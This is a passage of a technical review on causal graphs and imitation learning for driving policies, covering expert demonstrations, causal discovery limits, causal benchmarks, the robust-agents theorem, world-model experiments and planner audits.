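| Target point combined with the scene earlier | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| Full system with more data and sensors | 62 | 95.2 |
| LEAD expert | 73 | 96.8 |

The second row isolates the effect of the demonstrations. They raised the score on long routes by half but hardly changed it on short ones, where a policy has less time to make a serious mistake. The new expert drives about as well as the old one, which scored 73 and 97.0, so better driving by the expert does not explain the learner's improvement. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from hiding road users and how much from the more cautious driving.

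The original network tended to steer straight at its target point, sometimes through other traffic. Changing the target points weakened this habit and reduced most kinds of infraction. It also increased deviations from the route, because steering at the target had brought the car back after it drifted, which partly compensated for the lack of recovery examples. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap between the network and the expert to this weakness of behaviour cloning, and suggest DAgger or reinforcement learning as the next step.

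The full system still drove poorly in an unfamiliar town. On long routes in CARLA's Town13, its distance-adjusted driving score was 4.0 when trained without data from that town and 14.7 when trained with it. The original expert scored 58.5. The previous network scored 2.1 without training data from the town, so the changes to the demonstrations, network, sensors and amount of data together roughly doubled that score.

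LEAD does not need a complete causal graph, but it uses causal knowledge, because someone has to work out what the expert responds to and whether the learner can see it. This is feasible when the expert is a rule-based program whose inputs an engineer can edit. A human driver, however, can't be made to forget a pedestrian seen a moment ago, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the approach extends to human demonstrations.

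### Shifts that never occur in training

Closed-loop training exposes a shortcut only if the policy's actions change the correlation behind it. For example, the car's braking does not affect a roadside sign that switches on one step after a hazard appears. Every round of DAgger in a town with such signs would therefore reproduce the original correlation between signs and hazards. The policy would continue to brake only when the sign was on and the detector reported a hazard, so it would never brake in a town without signs.

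Tagor and colleagues' maze experiments show the same failure in simulated robots. Several of the methods that relied on the misleading compass had also acted during training, but none of them reached the goal in the ant mazes after the wind changed. The robots could not influence the wind, so their actions did not separate it from the compass reading. Supporters of interaction can reply that these methods lacked the history of states and actions that the causal versions had, and Swamy and colleagues' theory suggests that this history might have helped.

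Results from nuPlan suggest a similar limit. The training data contained no scenes from nuPlan's "starting left turn" category. On these scenes, DriveMLP scored 88.6 with replayed traffic and 74.1 with reactive traffic, compared with 86.7 and 72.5 for Diffusion Planner, so closed-loop training gave it only a small advantage on an unfamiliar manoeuvre. On the 80 rare and difficult scenarios of another benchmark, InterPlan, DriveMLP scored 37.1, while PLUTO, which learns from recordings but also receives the centre lines of possible routes, scored 49.3.

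A simulator can also introduce regularities of its own. In a replayed drive, the car behind slows down shortly after the expert braked, whatever the ego vehicle does. A policy could earn reward by treating that car's deceleration as a sign that it should be braking too:

expert's braking → following car slows → learner brakes.

On a real road, the following car would slow only after the ego vehicle had braked, so the signal would come too late. Training in this simulator would not reveal the mistake, because the following car never responds to the ego vehicle. Replacing the recordings with reactive traffic would remove this regularity but also undermine DriveMLP's reward, because the expert's recorded path may no longer be the right one to follow once other drivers respond to the ego vehicle.

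Such regularities seem to have done limited harm to DriveMLP. Its score fell from 90.4 to 86.5 when the other vehicles reacted according to a standard car-following formula, while the score of Flow Planner, the best earlier planner trained on recordings in this comparison, fell from 90.4 to 83.3. DriveMLP had never trained with reactive traffic, so it coped with at least one change in other drivers' behaviour. Real drivers vary more than the formula does, and Canevaro and colleagues acknowledge that moving planners of this kind from simulation to the road remains difficult. LEAD's closed-loop results also come only from simulation. Adding its data to training on real recordings raised NAVSIM scores slightly, from 85.4 to 86.4 on the first version, but the team used only the perception labels, so the gain does not show whether the driving behaviour transfers.

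An engineer could address this by varying more of the simulator. If the roadside signs switched on at random in half of the training towns, a policy that depended on them would fail there and learn to use the detector instead. The engineer would not need to draw a graph or know how the expert makes decisions, but would have to think of varying the signs, out of the thousands of simulator features that could vary.

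## Whether the causal graph of a road scene can be known

An engineer training a policy in a simulator has to guess which of the simulator's regularities could mislead the policy. With a correct causal graph, the engineer could instead trace every path by which an input correlates with the expert's action. The four positions differ first on whether anyone can obtain such a graph for real traffic.

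To draw the causal graph of a road scene, an engineer must know which variables exist and which arrows join them. For a driver waiting to turn across oncoming traffic, the variables might include the gap, the speed of the oncoming car and a flash of its headlights. An arrow from the flash to the waiting driver's decision belongs in the graph only where people use a flash to mean "go ahead". Some common causes may be missing from the recordings, such as low sun that dazzles both drivers. The structure may also change over time, because the gap stops mattering once a signal holds back the oncoming traffic.

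### Different graphs for the same recordings

In the earlier example of a red signal, a queue and a braking car, the signal and the braking are independent once the queue is known. That independence fits three graphs equally well:

- signal → queue → braking
- signal ← queue ← braking
- signal ← queue → braking

A method that relies on independences cannot choose among graphs that imply the same ones. It can recognise a collider, which implies different independences from a chain or a fork. Three variables allow 25 graphs without cycles, but independence tests can sort these into only 11 groups. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) calls this a fundamental limitation of such methods.

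Time order rules out many candidate causal graphs, since braking now cannot have turned the signal red a minute ago. It does not rule out hidden common causes. Suppose a bus always pulls away a moment before the ego vehicle. The ego driver may be responding to the bus, or both drivers may be responding to a signal that the camera does not show.

Many discovery methods assume that there are no hidden common causes, an assumption that *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) calls "inevitably violated" in the real world. The Fast Causal Inference algorithm drops this assumption, but the graph it returns leaves some arrows without a definite direction. De Haan and colleagues regard causal inference from observation as impossible in general, so their search uses interventions.

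### When independences mislead

Algorithms that learn a graph from data usually delete an arrow when they find an independence. This step is valid only under faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data follows from the graph. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists three ways faithfulness can fail, all of which occur in driving: effects that cancel, causes that matter only in combination, and deterministic relations.

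A driver who holds a steady speed in hilly country uses the throttle to cancel the effect of gradient on speed. Suppose each 1% of gradient slows the car by 3 km/h, and the driver's extra throttle speeds it up by 3 km/h. The recordings then show no correlation between gradient and speed, and an algorithm that assumes faithfulness returns a graph in which gradient does not affect speed. Chen and colleagues defended the assumption by arguing that almost all models satisfy it, since coefficients picked at random almost never cancel exactly. But much of driving consists of cancelling disturbances, so drivers' throttle responses are not random.

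Causes can matter only in combination, as on Road B, where braking is right on a dry surface and wrong on a wet one. The road is wet half the time, and the expert brakes half the time on either surface. Neither braking nor the surface is therefore related to the outcome on its own, although together they determine it.

Determinism matters most for imitation, because the expert may be a program that computes its action from its inputs by a fixed formula. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives the simplest case, a chain X → Y → Z in which Y is a function of X. Once X is known, Y adds no information, so Y and Z are independent given X even though Y causes Z. X and Z are also independent given Y. The PC algorithm, a standard method, starts with every pair of variables linked and deletes a link when it finds the pair independent, either outright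 or given other variables. It would delete both links to Z, even though Z correlates with X and Y.

The dashboard light has exactly this structure. The expert brakes whenever a hazard is present and never otherwise, so the columns for "hazard" and "braking" in the recordings are identical. Two graphs then fit equally well:

- hazard → braking → light
- braking ← hazard → light

The graph without an arrow from braking to the light would be correct for the roadside sign. An engineer who wrongly applied it to the light would expect a policy that copies the light to do as well on the road as in the recordings, but that policy would never brake. Recordings of a slightly erratic human can reveal more about the graph than those of a perfectly consistent program, because if the human occasionally brakes for no reason, the light comes on without a hazard, which shows that braking turns it on.

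A causal graph can sometimes be discovered even when some of its relations are deterministic. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) adapts the faithfulness assumption to linear models with deterministic relations, and the adapted version almost always holds if the coefficients are independent random draws. This result does not cover a rule such as "brake if the gap is under ten metres", which is not linear.

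### Links that appear and vanish

Howard and Kunze (2023) explain in *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour* that traffic is difficult for methods based on recordings because the links between drivers change from moment to moment and one driver rarely influences another. A car affects the one behind it when it brakes nearby, but hardly at all once it is 200 metres ahead. Many methods assume that the same causal links hold throughout, so they average over both situations.

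The number of possible arrows between road users grows quickly, from 20 with five road users to 132 with twelve. Because vehicles enter and leave, an engineer may define variables by role, such as "the vehicle ahead", instead of by vehicle. This keeps the number of variables fixed, but their values can jump when a different vehicle fills the role. When the vehicle ahead turns off, for example, the gap may change from 15 metres to 80 although nobody has accelerated.

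Drivers also influence each other in both directions. When two cars meet at a narrow stretch of road, each may slow because the other is advancing. Standard causal graphs do not allow such a loop, so the engineer has to unroll it in time:

car A now → car B next → car A after that.

When two cars react to each other, their causal graph can be unrolled over time, so that each car's action affects the other car at a later time step. This works only if the recording is fast enough. The labelled frames in nuScenes are half a second apart, so if one car reacts to another within 0.4 seconds, both changes can first appear in the same frame, and the labels don't show which came first.

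### Simulated alternatives to real scenes

Howard and Kunze avoid experiments on public roads by changing recorded scenes in a simulator. They also replace continuous speed curves with a short list of decisions, so the method works as follows:

1. From each car's acceleration, the program extracts decisions to adopt a new speed. A decision counts if the change takes at least one second and amounts to at least 1 m/s.
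2. The program pairs an earlier decision by one car with a later decision by another.
3. It simulates the scene with both decisions, without the earlier one, without the later one, and with neither.
4. It reports a link if the earlier decision made the later one necessary to avoid a collision, or made it possible without one.

Suppose a leading car slows and the car behind slows two seconds later. If the follower had not slowed, it would have hit the leader. If neither had slowed, there would have been no collision. The leader's decision therefore made the follower's necessary, so the program draws an arrow from the leader's decision to the follower's.

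Howard and Kunze tested this on 3,396 scenes from highD, a dataset of German motorway recordings. Each scene contained a leader, a follower and a third car in another lane, and they took the correct graph to be a single arrow from leader to follower. They scored the methods by F1, which combines the share of reported arrows that are correct with the share of correct arrows found. A perfect score is 1, and tossing a coin for each of the six possible arrows would give about 0.25.

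The collision test scored 0.649. A version that compared outcomes by the driver's reward, calculated from speed, collisions and time to collision, scored 0.514 at best, and a mixture of the two scored 0.643. The collision test scored about 0.2 higher than DYNOTEARS, the best of the methods that use only the recordings. It averaged 3.2 seconds per scene, compared with 0.4 for DYNOTEARS.

This is good evidence that simulated alternatives contain information that the recordings lack, but weaker evidence that anyone can recover the causal graph of a road scene. Even in the simplest traffic, with three cars on a straight road, a score of 0.649 means roughly a third of the links are wrong or missing. Nobody verified the "correct" graph by intervention, since it rests on the assumption that followers respond to leaders and that cars in other lanes do not matter.

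The test can also miss influences that do not involve a collision. If a driver slows out of courtesy for a merging car that had enough room anyway, removing the courtesy causes no crash, so the program finds no link. The simulation also relies on causal assumptions, namely that drivers choose and pursue a target speed in a particular way and that they act to avoid collisions.

### A simulated city with known links

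In a simulator, researchers can set the causal links and then check whether a method finds them. *CausalCity* (McDuff, Song and colleagues, 2021) provides a simulated city district for this purpose. It links two cars by giving both the same list of manoeuvres and starting one ahead of the other. In a scene with twelve cars and three linked pairs, only 3 of the 132 possible directed links exist. A method that reported no links would be about 98% accurate, so F1 is a better measure than accuracy.

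McDuff and colleagues tested two neural methods for graph discovery on two versions of a simulated road scene. In the simple version, every car moves at constant speed. In the full version, cars stop at signals and brake for one another, so a follower may catch its leader at a red light or lose it at the next one. The methods generally recovered the causal links between cars less accurately in the full version, and did worse as the number of cars increased. They did better when a larger share of the cars had links.

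However, the links themselves are questionable. The shared list of manoeuvres is a common cause of both cars' paths. If someone forced the leader to turn off, the follower would still carry out its own list. In the simple version, the cars do not react to one another, so by the definition of an intervention the graph should have no arrow between them. The benchmark therefore measures whether a method can find matching paths, which is easier than finding influence. Teng and colleagues' test with three simulated cars avoids this problem because one car did copy another's action.

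McDuff and colleagues also acknowledge that the traffic in CausalCity is far from realistic driver behaviour. Success there would not show that a method can handle a real street, although a method that fails there would probably struggle on a real street too.

### A learned graph of lane changes

Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026) combine expert knowledge with causal discovery from real data in *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving*. They describe each vehicle in the highD dataset by 47 variables and by whether it will keep its lane or move left or right. Before training, they forbid causal arrows that contradict time, physics or definitions. For example, a future lane change cannot affect the present gap, and dense traffic cannot cause the rush hour. A neural method called DECI then uses 450,000 samples to learn which of the remaining arrows belong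 in the graph.

The learned graph contains chains such as

rush hour → traffic density → gap → time to collision → manoeuvre.

This looks sensible, partly because the researchers had already excluded many implausible directions. The arrow from time-to-collision is also hard to interpret. Time-to-collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so if all three are measured exactly, it adds no information beyond the other two. The data could not then show whether drivers respond to time-to-collision or to the gap and closing speed.

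Manzour and colleagues convert each measurement into categories such as "close" or "critical", which makes the relation between gap, closing speed and time inexact. A 20-metre gap closing at 5 m/s gives 4 seconds and a 12-metre gap closing at 6 m/s gives 2 seconds, but both gaps might count as "close" and both speeds as "much faster". The time category then keeps detail that the other categories have lost, and it could receive its own arrow for that reason alone.

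Three refutation tests checked the estimated effects. A placebo test replaces the variable with random values, which should reduce its estimated effect to zero. Another test adds a random variable as if it were a common cause, which should barely change the estimate. The last repeats the estimate on 80% of the data. The table shows how much each change raises the estimated probability of a lane change. Its final row gives results from the same tests for the invented dashboard light, where the outcome is braking and the engineer has left the hazard out of the graph.

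| Change | Estimated effect | Placebo | Random common cause | 80% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways speed, from centred to moving right | 0.498 | −0.001 | 0.501 | 0.505 |
| Time to collision with the car ahead, from diverging fast to critical | 0.451 | 0.002 | 0.455 | 0.445 |
| Speed relative to the car ahead, from similar to much faster | 0.379 | 0.000 | 0.377 | 0.370 |
| Dashboard light, from off to on (invented) | 0.889 | about 0 | about 0.889 | about 0.889 |

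The light passes all three tests even though it has no causal effect on the expert's braking. A random variable cannot substitute for the missing hazard because it is unrelated to both the light and the braking. The tests can detect an estimate that depends on chance or on a small part of the data, but not a real confounder that the graph omits. Manzour and colleagues acknowledge that passing the tests does not prove causality.

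Their follow-up experiment illustrates the risk. Sideways motion had some of the strongest effects, about 0.4 to 0.6, when they measured time back from the moment the car reached the lane marking. When they used only data from before the sideways motion began, its effect fell to between 0.07 and 0.09. Removing both sideways-motion variables then only lowered the F1 score for the final second from 78.5% to 78.1%.

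They present this as support for the method, because variables with weak estimated effects proved unnecessary. The result also suggests that the original graph treated an early sign of the lane change as its cause. The driver's decision to change lanes, which no sensor records, causes both the sideways motion and the crossing of the line. A policy that learned to change lanes whenever it was already drifting sideways would repeat the inertia problem.

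### Scene graphs checked by people

An engineer can also ask people, or a large AI model, which road users matter in a particular scene. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, did both for 850 scenes from nuScenes. They sorted visible things into three groups:

- "Active" things influence the ego vehicle now. Removing them from the previous two seconds would have changed its speed, acceleration or heading.
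- "Dormant" things could become active through one realistic change within half a second, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.
- "Distractors" are visible but have no plausible influence, such as a car parked well clear of the lane.

The graphs also contain arrows between other road users, and two-headed arrows for hidden common causes. Two cars that brake together for something outside the picture would have a two-headed arrow between them.

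The language model Claude Opus 4.6 drafted each graph from camera images, an overhead map and the positions and speeds of nearby road users. Human reviewers then checked every graph and corrected 46% of the 3,189 valid ones. About nine in ten corrections changed a thing's causal status, most often by reclassifying a supposed cause as a distractor. Chembu and colleagues take this as evidence that leading models do not yet identify causal structure reliably, though they acknowledge that imperfect prompts may have contributed to the errors.

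The corrected graphs were used to build 7,285 questions. Some are about which object is constraining the car, what would happen if a signal changed, or whether the car would still have stopped without a particular pedestrian. One type requires the complete set of variables to adjust for when isolating an object's effect. A separate check of 365 questions found errors in three (0.82%).

The test covered 13 models, ten of them vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and produce both text and a driving path. Most had about 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest systems. Guessing would score 45.8%. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model, did best with 70.6%, and the best driving model scored 69.3%. Four driving models scored below 40%, partly because answers in the wrong format counted as mistakes.

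The models' accuracy on the questions was only weakly correlated with their path error (about −0.1). UniDrive-VLA predicted the recorded paths most accurately, with an average error of 0.68 metres, but ranked seventh on the questions. When the team replaced Alpamayo-1.5's written reasoning with contradictory reasoning in a single scene, the model's planned path stayed the same. A model's correct description of a causal graph is therefore poor evidence that its driving depends on that graph.

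The low error rate also needs careful interpretation, because reviewers can agree that a lead car made the driver slow down without anyone having tested what the driver would do if it were absent. The driver may have slowed to look for a parking space. The labels record what informed people believe about the scene, which is often enough for a green light or a pedestrian on a crossing but less reliable for a driver's habits and intentions.

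### How much of the graph a policy needs

Supporters of a given graph can reply that an engineer doesn't need to know all of it. An adjustment set only has to block the non-causal paths between the action and the outcome, so many uncertain arrows make no difference.

Partial knowledge of the causal graph is enough only if it includes the arrows that determine which inputs are safe. In Zhang and colleagues' highway example, the only safe input was the speed of the car in front. Suppose the engineer doesn't know whether that speed influences the left car's braking or the braking influences the speed. In the first case, the speed remains a safe input. In the second, it is a descendant of a collider, so using it opens the path through the hidden light and weather, and no admissible set remains.

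*Local Causal Discovery for Estimating Causal Effects* (2023) develops the idea of learning only part of a graph. Its method returns a set of possible effects rather than a single one, which better reflects the uncertainty when several graphs fit the data. The paper also compares two algorithms that rely on different faithfulness conditions, so one can sometimes work where the other fails. However, a single unfaithful mechanism can violate both sets of conditions.

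Road B shows what one missing arrow can do. Both drivers there respond to a hidden light, and the wet road affects both the left driver's braking and the outcome:

expert brakes ← light → left car brakes ← wet road → outcome.

Suppose the engineer forgets that the left driver also responds to the wet road:

expert brakes ← light → left car brakes, and separately wet road → outcome.

In the mistaken graph, no path leads from the expert's braking through the left car to the outcome, so the π-backdoor criterion allows the left car as an input. The engineer has good reason to include it, because it helps predict the expert. According to the theorem, the policy should then match the expert's 50% share of good outcomes, but it achieves 33%. No independence test on the recordings can expose the mistake, because the recordings contain neither the light nor the road surface.

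Adding a doubtful arrow is safer than leaving it out, because an input set that passes the test in a graph with extra arrows still passes when those arrows are removed. But extra arrows can also rule out input sets that would work. If the engineer also allows for a direct effect of the hidden light on the outcome, the criterion rejects every input set, including the empty set, which would have matched the expert.

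## Whether a causal graph makes driving policies generalise better

A causal graph of the road scene, even a correct one, is worth drawing only if the resulting policy handles change better than a policy trained by plain imitation. The four positions also differ on whether it does. Few of the experiments described so far can settle the question, because most changed several things at once. In the robot mazes, the causal policies stopped using a misleading compass but also gained a short history of states and actions. CausalVAD scored higher, but it also had 4.7 million extra parameters.

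### What a fair comparison requires

In a fair test, researchers train the same network on the same data, once with the graph and once without it, then compare the two policies under a shift they specified in advance.

The data must match because more varied recordings can improve a policy on their own. The network and the training method must match because they can change whether an input helps or hurts. Ego status, for example, slightly lowered DriveMLP's score under behaviour cloning but raised it by more than 11 points in closed-loop training. A graph that led engineers to leave out ego status would therefore have looked helpful under behaviour cloning and harmful in closed-loop training.

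An invented example shows why the researchers must name the shift beforehand. One policy bases its actions on the roadside sign from the earlier sections and agrees with the expert on 98% of steps. Another ignores the sign, in line with the causal graph, and relies on a hazard detector that is right 95% of the time.

| Test | Copies the sign | Uses the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Town in the recordings | 98% | 95% |
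| Town without signs | 90% | 95% |
| First town in fog, with the detector right 80% of the time | 98% | 80% |

In the town without signs, the first policy never brakes, and its 90% comes entirely from steps with no hazard. Someone who picked the test after seeing the results could use this table to argue for or against the graph. The graph supports a prediction only about the town without signs, because in the graph the sign can change without affecting the expert.

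A further control is to train a policy with an incorrect graph that keeps the same number of inputs. Removing inputs can reduce overfitting no matter which ones are removed, so the policy with the correct graph should outperform this control as well as the policy that uses every input. Each version also needs several training runs, because results vary with the random seed.

### Richens and Everitt's theorem

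In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) instead start with an agent that already copes with many shifts and work out what it must have learned.

The measure of success is regret, the gap between the agent's expected score and the best score that any policy could achieve in the same conditions. The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. Examples are setting every signal to red and adding 10 km/h to every approaching car's speed. A mixture is a random choice among several such interventions, with given probabilities.

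Richens and Everitt consider an agent that chooses the best policy under every mixture of local interventions. They prove that, for almost all environments, its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the score, including hidden ones. If the agent has a small regret δ instead of none, its policies determine an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to δ. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out a low-regret policy for each mixture of interventions.

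The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's best decision changes. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives a small numerical example that also works for traffic. Suppose a program beside a junction predicts whether the next car will stop, and scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The car drives on with probability 0.7 at an amber signal and 0.1 at a red one. An examiner doesn't know these probabilities, but can ask the program for its best prediction under any intervention.

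The examiner describes a mixture in which the signal is amber with probability q and somebody forces the car to stop in the remaining cases. The prediction "drives on" is then right with probability 0.7q, and "stops" with probability 1 − 0.7q. The program switches between them where the two are equal:

0.7q = 1 − 0.7q, so q = 5/7.

The examiner sees only the switch at q = 5/7 and calculates 1/(2q) = 0.7 from it. For the red signal, the examiner uses a mixture that forces the car to drive on in the remaining cases. The switch comes at q = 5/9, which gives a 0.9 probability of stopping. The car therefore behaves differently under the two signals, so the graph needs an arrow from the signal to the car. The full procedure starts with the variables that directly affect the score and works back through their causes.

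If the program has some regret, the examiner can estimate the probability less precisely. A program whose regret can be as high as 0.1 may switch anywhere between q = 0.64 and q = 0.79, so the examiner can conclude only that the probability lies between 0.64 and 0.78. The examiner would then miss an influence that changed the probability by two percentage points. Richens and Everitt therefore allow the recovered graph to leave out weak arrows.

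### How well the assumptions fit driving

Richens and Everitt's theorem applies only to tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect the relevant part of the environment. The program beside the junction meets this condition because its prediction doesn't affect the car. A driving policy doesn't meet it, because braking changes the gap and may make the car behind brake too. Richens and Everitt expected that others could lift this restriction.

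Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version for agents that do change their environment. Their workshop paper motivates it with an automated car that affects lane occupancy, traffic flow and other drivers. Its algorithm also relies on strong assumptions:

- The examiner knows all the variables, including every common cause, and the exact scoring rule.
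- The examiner already knows how the agent's decision affects the variables it influences directly.
- The agent supplies an optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions.

The second assumption is awkward for a car that has to merge. If the driver behind responds directly to the car's movement, the examiner must know the probabilities of that response from the start, even though these are among the things a merging policy most needs to learn. On the third assumption, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) describes the extension to imperfect policies as work in progress.

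No test drive comes close to covering the required range of shifts, which includes changes to every relevant variable and to hidden causes. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to reveal a less complete causal model. A policy that handles rain and two unfamiliar towns may therefore contain some causal knowledge but far less than a full causal graph of traffic.

Low regret is also a different goal from steady performance. In Tagor and colleagues' example of two routes, a robot that always took the sheltered route succeeded 75% of the time in any weather, without knowing anything about the wind. On a calm day the exposed route always works, so this policy has a regret of 25 percentage points and the theorem does not apply to it. Similarly, an automated car that drove very slowly everywhere might satisfy a safety regulator with much less causal knowledge than a car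 that drove as well as possible in every condition.

### Containing causal knowledge and receiving a graph

The theorem concerns the information a robust policy contains, not how the policy acquired it. A revised version of *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes the policy as "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model. Anyone who could observe how the policy responds to enough interventions could reconstruct that model, but no part of the network has to be structured like a graph.

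A policy may also not use the graph that an engineer supplies. For example, CausalVAD's training allows the network to set its causal correction to zero. Conversely, a network that trains in closed loop may learn how braking affects the gap even if nobody has drawn an arrow between them. The theorem therefore does not directly support the claim that engineers must supply the graph.

Learning without a causal graph has a limit. Richens and Everitt point out that if the direction of a causal arrow cannot be inferred from the training data, no method can use those data to guarantee low regret under every shift that depends on that direction. Roads A and B from the drone example pose a similar problem, which a larger network would not solve. The missing information has to come from an engineer's assumption, an intervention or a new sensor.

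Supporters of training without a graph can accept this, because trial drives are interventions. Richens and Everitt suggest that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model. They add that a simple reward may not be enough, because the agent must still be able to identify the model from its training experience.

A later paper, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), proves that an agent able to achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. This result is closer to driving in one respect, because it concerns tasks with many steps. But such a model can predict what follows an action without necessarily separating all the causes in the scene, so the result supports world models more directly than it supports causal graphs.

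### World models with and without a graph

Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, tests whether supplying a graph helps in practice. The experiment comes close to the fair comparison described above, but its networks are world models, not driving policies. Each network predicts the next state from the recent states and the agents' actions. A planner could use these predictions to compare possible actions, but a more accurate world model does not guarantee better driving.

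Ghosh used three simulated tasks:

- In Two-Door, agents in a grid of rooms must open a red door and then a blue one.
- In Navigation, two to four agents must reach their goals without colliding.
- In Giveway, two agents meet in a corridor too narrow for them to pass, so one has to wait in a recess.

Giveway resembles two cars meeting on a narrow street, and Navigation, like driving, requires avoiding collisions. The tasks have little else in common with traffic. Programs produced all the demonstrations, and the models received lists of state variables instead of camera images.

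In the demonstrations, each agent acted at random with probability σ and otherwise followed its expert policy. The random actions are interventions because an agent's hidden intentions do not affect them. The PCMCI+ algorithm then estimated a causal graph from each dataset. Five kinds of world model used this graph, most of them as a soft mask that scaled down inputs with weak causal links. A sixth, AWM, used no graph.

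Ghosh pooled 1,240 trained models and tested them on agents whose behaviour was far from the demonstrations. Within comparable groups, graph error and prediction error had a correlation of +0.59, so models with better graphs also predicted better. Once Ghosh held σ fixed, the correlation fell to −0.01. Exploration appears to have improved both the graphs and the predictions:

graph error ← strength of exploration → prediction error.

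AWM is a useful check because it never received a graph, so its predictions could not depend on one. Its errors still correlated at +0.69 with the errors of the graphs estimated from the same data. In direct comparisons with AWM on matched data, the graph gave three of the other models no significant advantage and made a model with memory worse.

The statistical account has a gap. Ghosh reports correlations of −0.75 between σ and graph error and −0.48 between σ and prediction error. If these came from the same groups as the +0.59, the partial correlation controlling for σ would be about +0.40. But the groups are defined as already holding the level of intervention fixed, which would leave nothing to correct for. The calculations presumably used different groupings. The check with AWM and the matched comparisons are the stronger evidence, and they do not depend on this point.

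The study also does not show how much a correct graph from an engineer would have helped, because PCMCI+ estimated the graphs from data. In Two-Door, the mask let through 21 or 22 of the 29 inputs, so the masked network was nearly the same as the unmasked one.

In some altered versions of Two-Door, however, the graph made a clear difference. The table compares Ghosh's main masked model, ICWM, with AWM when both models received only part of the state. A ratio below 1 means the model with the graph made smaller errors.

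| Change to the room | Error with the graph, relative to AWM |
|---|---|
| Stretched, in the part that training had covered | 0.53 |
| Agents that walk into a wall re-enter from the opposite side | 1.03 |
| Door states swapped | 0.007, for the agents' own states |

Neither model could predict the swapped doors. The apparent 140-fold improvement in the last figure arose because the graph kept wrong door predictions from spoiling the prediction of where the agents would go. In a car, a similar mask might stop a faulty rain sensor from disturbing the forecast of a pedestrian's path. The mask had no effect when the rule of movement changed, because it only lists the relevant inputs and does not include the rule that connects them.

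When the models could see the whole state of the stretched room, the mask made them less accurate because it weakened useful inputs. Wrong graphs did more harm, and deliberately corrupting the mask multiplied the median error in each of the six groups of environments by a factor of between 1.16 and 17.9.

Random exploration taught the models more about the training room, but this did not carry over to rooms that Ghosh rotated, mirrored or stretched. Errors in those rooms were typically 1.9 times those in the training room after almost no random exploration, and 5.3 times after almost entirely random exploration. For a driving policy, this suggests that varied behaviour in one town may be a poor substitute for recordings from several towns. Ghosh also advises against uniformly random actions outside simulation without a separate safety layer.

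*CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) adds a module that learns a causal graph among a visual world model's internal variables. It reports that the resulting models generalise better and make more consistent counterfactual predictions than non-causal world models. The module also comes with its own staged training, so a comparison with the original world models alone would not show how much the graph contributes. A comparison with the same module, but with the graph's arrows scrambled, would show this.

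### Changing who is in the scene

Researchers can also test a trained model by changing one road user in the scene and checking whether the output changes only when it should. Roelofs and colleagues did this for forecasting models in 2022 with a benchmark called CausalAgents. It removes road users labelled as non-causal, meaning that their presence does not directly affect the ego vehicle's behaviour. A good forecast of the ego vehicle's path should stay much the same after the removal. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) says this work showed that many forecasting models are too sensitive to such road users.

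A sensitive model is not always wrong, though. Suppose a driver can see a child standing between two parked vans, but the sensors detect only the vans. The vans do not affect what the driver does, but they are the model's only evidence that somebody might step out. As in Kumor and colleagues' car horn example, a learner with poorer information than the expert may need evidence that the expert ignored.

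Schofield and colleagues used the CausalAgents labels to test learned traffic simulators, in which engineers might train driving policies. They first let the world model TrafficBots V1.5 control everyone in a recorded scene. They then forced the ego vehicle to follow its recorded path while the model controlled the rest of the traffic, and measured how realistic that traffic remained. Fixing the ego vehicle's path is an intervention, so a model that had learned how drivers respond to one another should adapt to it.

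In one scene, the model predicted that the ego vehicle would drive through a junction. The ego vehicle instead stopped when the signal turned yellow, as it had in the recording, and the simulated car behind ran into it. A policy trained in this simulator would learn that stopping at a yellow signal leads to a crash.

Schofield and colleagues counted a scene as a failure of the traffic simulation if a realism score fell by more than 0.05, the gap between TrafficBots and the leading model on a public leaderboard. The model failed in 16.7% of 4,393 scenes when they scored only the road users included in the standard benchmark, and in 24.8% when they added those labelled as causal. The average change in realism was 0.042 for causal road users and 0.025 for the standard group, so the simulation was less reliable for the road users that matter most to the policy.

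The score behind these percentages covers speed, acceleration and position on the road as well as crashes, so they are not crash rates. They still show a weakness in the case for training without a graph, because a learned simulator may respond wrongly to the policy's actions. Schofield and colleagues propose "control dropout", which makes some vehicles follow their recorded paths while the simulator trains, so that it has to respond to vehicles it does not control. This method does not require anyone to draw a graph.

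### Auditing a planner with physics

Guo and colleagues designed CADET to examine a planner that has already finished training. It removes one detected object at a time from the planner's internal list and measures how far the planned path moves. It then estimates from the object's position, speed and class whether the object could physically affect the ego vehicle. The audit score is

influence on the plan × (1 − physical relevance) × (1 + λ × variation),

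where "variation" measures how much the influence differs between conditions such as weather or time of day, and λ sets its weight. Suppose the removal of a car ahead and the removal of a roadside skip move the plan equally far, so both have an influence of 1. With invented relevances of 0.9 and 0.05 and no variation, their scores are 0.1 and 0.95. CADET also protects any object with high physical relevance, so it flags only the skip and can then hide it from the planner.

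Real recordings do not show which objects a planner should ignore, so Guo and colleagues built synthetic scenes in which they set whether each object was a real cause or a misleading one. CADET found the misleading objects with an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.50 for the next-best training-free method. It hid fewer than 13% of the objects and did not change the planner's response to real causes.

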